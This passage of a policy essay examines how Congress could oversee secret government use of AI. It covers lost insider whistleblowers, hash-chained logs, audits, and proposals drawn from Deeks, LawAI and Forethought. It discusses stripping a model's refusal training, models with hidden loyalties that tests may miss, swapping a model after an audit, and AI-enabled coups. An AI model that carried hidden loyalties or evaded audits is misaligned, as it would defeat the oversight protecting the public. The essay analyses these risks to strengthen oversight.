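An agency that automates its work needs fewer insiders who could report an abuse. In a hypothetical case where each insider independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting an abuse in a given year, a program with 300 insiders has about a 95 percent chance of at least one report that year, while a program with ten has about a 10 percent chance. An operation with fewer insiders may also choose them for loyalty, which would lower the chance further.

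Officials can also restrain a program by refusing to carry it out. In 2004 President Bush changed the NSA's surveillance after senior Justice Department officials prepared to resign. Replacing officials with AI software would remove the threat of resignation as a check. Developers can train the software to refuse some requests, but someone with enough access may be able to remove that training.

People at AI companies could partly replace the missing insiders. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development. In September an Anthropic researcher resigned and publicly warned about the technology. But an engineer who helped build a model may never learn how an agency uses it on a classified network. Employees who speak up may also lose their jobs. OpenAI fired three people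 in October, and one of them said it was for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

### What private companies know

Private companies have long held evidence about secret programs. Telegraph companies supplied the NSA with messages under SHAMROCK, and the A-12's contractors had accurate cost data. AI companies probably know even more, because they train the models and study their failures, while an agency may see only the finished product.

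Deeks hopes that companies can restrain the government because agencies need their expertise. There is some evidence for this. Companies set rules for how customers may use their models, and Anthropic's policies have applied to its government customers too. But after a dispute over such limits, the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred defense contractors from using its technology. Anthropic sued. A company with less money or more dependence on government work might have given in.

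Patel doubts that companies will be much of a check. They want the government's business and have often warned that regulation would slow innovation. Deeks acknowledges that companies may misdescribe their training data or how well their systems work.

Congress could also demand records from the companies. The law firm WilmerHale's client note *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) predicts more congressional oversight after the November election. It advises AI companies to review their past dealings with the government and prepare for inquiries early in the new Congress.

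A subpoena to a company can still lead to a fight with the president. In 1976 a House subcommittee subpoenaed AT&T for letters in which the FBI had requested wiretaps. AT&T was willing to comply, but the Ford administration sued to stop it. A federal appeals court declined to rule for either branch and pressed them to negotiate. A committee that subpoenaed an AI company for classified records could face a similar lawsuit, though it would be in a stronger position if it asked for unclassified test results.

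### Logs as evidence

AI could improve oversight in one respect, because a computer system can record each question an official asks, the answer, the model version and the time. Members at the early NSA briefings could not take notes, and the CIA edited its own account of what it told Nancy Pelosi. Complete logs would give overseers much better evidence.

But the CIA destroyed its interrogation tapes after Jane Harman had urged it to keep them, and it later removed documents from computers that Senate staff were using. An agency that controls the only copy of a log could likewise destroy or remove it.

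A common technique can make tampering with a log easier to detect. For each new entry, the system computes a short code, called a hash, from the entry and the previous hash, so changing an old entry changes every later hash. If the agency sent the latest hash to a committee each day, aides could later check whether the log they received matched it, without storing any secrets.

Overseers cannot use logs to find a conversation that was never logged, such as a question typed into a chatbot on a private phone, or to learn why a model gave a particular answer. The reported framework calls for logging who gains access to AI models, which is less than recording what they do with them.

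The law on keeping such records is also uncertain. Raskin and Garcia argue that the Presidential Records Act covers what Trump and his staff type into AI systems and the replies they receive. The National Archives tells agencies to keep AI material that they rely on for decisions or official business, but the agencies judge which uses qualify. Even if agencies keep everything, a committee with a few dozen aides could read only a sample. The aides should choose that sample themselves, because in the drone reviews the CIA selected the intelligence they saw.

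### Proposals for overseeing secret AI

Deeks wants Congress to pass a law on high-risk national security AI, modeled on the covert action statute. As Patel describes it, the law would restrict such systems, require reports on them and ban AI from nuclear command and control. Deeks also suggests a joint committee on AI with a permanent staff. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* goes further and proposes requiring congressional approval before the executive branch uses AI in designated high-risk areas.

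*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, proposes safeguards for developers and governments to keep a few people from using AI to seize power. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

| Proposal | Who would know | What they could verify | What they could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
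| Law modeled on covert action | The committees that receive reports | That officials approved a system; its performance only if they must report test results | Nothing directly, though Congress could refuse money |
| Joint committee on AI | Its members and permanent staff | Technical claims, if agencies grant access | Nothing, unless Congress gives it power over bills or money |
| Approval before use | Congress, at least in outline | The plan and its safeguards before use begins | The planned use, by withholding approval |
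| Forethought's safeguards | Auditors, several AI suppliers and technical staff in Congress | Whether a model obeys its rules or has hidden loyalties, as far as tests can tell | No veto for overseers; models would refuse to help with a coup |
| Evaluators inside developers | The evaluators and the company | The company's claims about its models | Nothing by law, though they could raise an alarm |

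A law like the covert action statute would require someone to sign for each risky system and notify Congress. But Patel notes that notice rules are designed for separate actions, while a military AI system may run all day and produce recommendations constantly. Congress would have to choose what triggers a report. Sensible triggers would include a system's first use, a serious error, and a change that gives the system more authority.

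A new version of a model can behave differently from the old one, but officials could present it as routine maintenance of a system they have already reported, much as the CIA treated the mining of Nicaragua's harbors as part of an operation it had already reported. Congress should not copy the Gang of Eight exception without guaranteeing expert staff, since eight party and committee leaders are unlikely to spot a flaw in a test of an AI system.

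A joint congressional committee on AI would help most with expertise. Deeks imagines it as an in-house think tank that studies AI's effects on society, with a subcommittee for national security. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had expertise but promoted the technology it oversaw. An AI committee could do the same, because many members of both parties believe the United States must beat China in AI. It would also need rights to information from the Pentagon and intelligence agencies, whose existing overseers would probably defend their jurisdiction.

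LawAI's plan is the only one of the five that would give Congress a direct veto. Congress would ban certain types of AI in each area it designated, and to lift a ban the president would have to submit a detailed proposal describing the system, its safeguards and its permitted uses. If Congress approved the proposal by passing a law, the plan would avoid the problem with the congressional vetoes that the Supreme Court struck down in 1983.

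The plan would be hard to use for secret systems, however. An adversary could learn from an open debate what the military was about to deploy, but if Congress debated in secret, most members would have to rely on a few colleagues. Congress could reduce the problem by approving a broad use in public and putting the technical details in a classified annex. The plan also depends on Congress identifying dangerous uses before an agency comes to rely on them, and on presidents obeying the ban when Congress cannot easily check.

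The Forethought paper puts less emphasis on notifying Congress. It recommends that independent groups test whether models follow their published rules, and that auditors look for secret loyalties, meaning training that would make a model covertly serve one person or group. It also advises militaries to buy AI from several suppliers, so that controlling one company or model wouldn't give anyone control of all their AI. These measures could work even if a president told Congress nothing. But tests may miss a well-hidden loyalty, and an agency could modify a model after the audit, so overseers would need proof that the version on the classified network is the one the auditors examined. The paper also recommends that governments build technical expertise in the legislature, which would help with every other proposal.

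Outside evaluators could catch problems before a model reaches the government, because they would see it during development and could question the engineers, which no committee aide can do now. But their access depends on the companies. On September 29, 2026, the heads or senior executives of six technology companies signed an accord with Trump that calls for partnerships with outside auditors and for reports to a committee of each company's board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Alaska Native News' *‘As Dangerous As It Is Absurd’*. Two weeks earlier, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups had told the Senate that companies decide how far such commitments go, and had asked for mandatory, independent audits.

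Even mandatory audits of developers would not show how an agency uses a model afterward. Congress could require some evaluators with security clearances to test the version on the classified network and report to both the agency and the intelligence and defense committees. Those committees would then have evidence from people who did not run the program, but they would still need votes in Congress to stop it.
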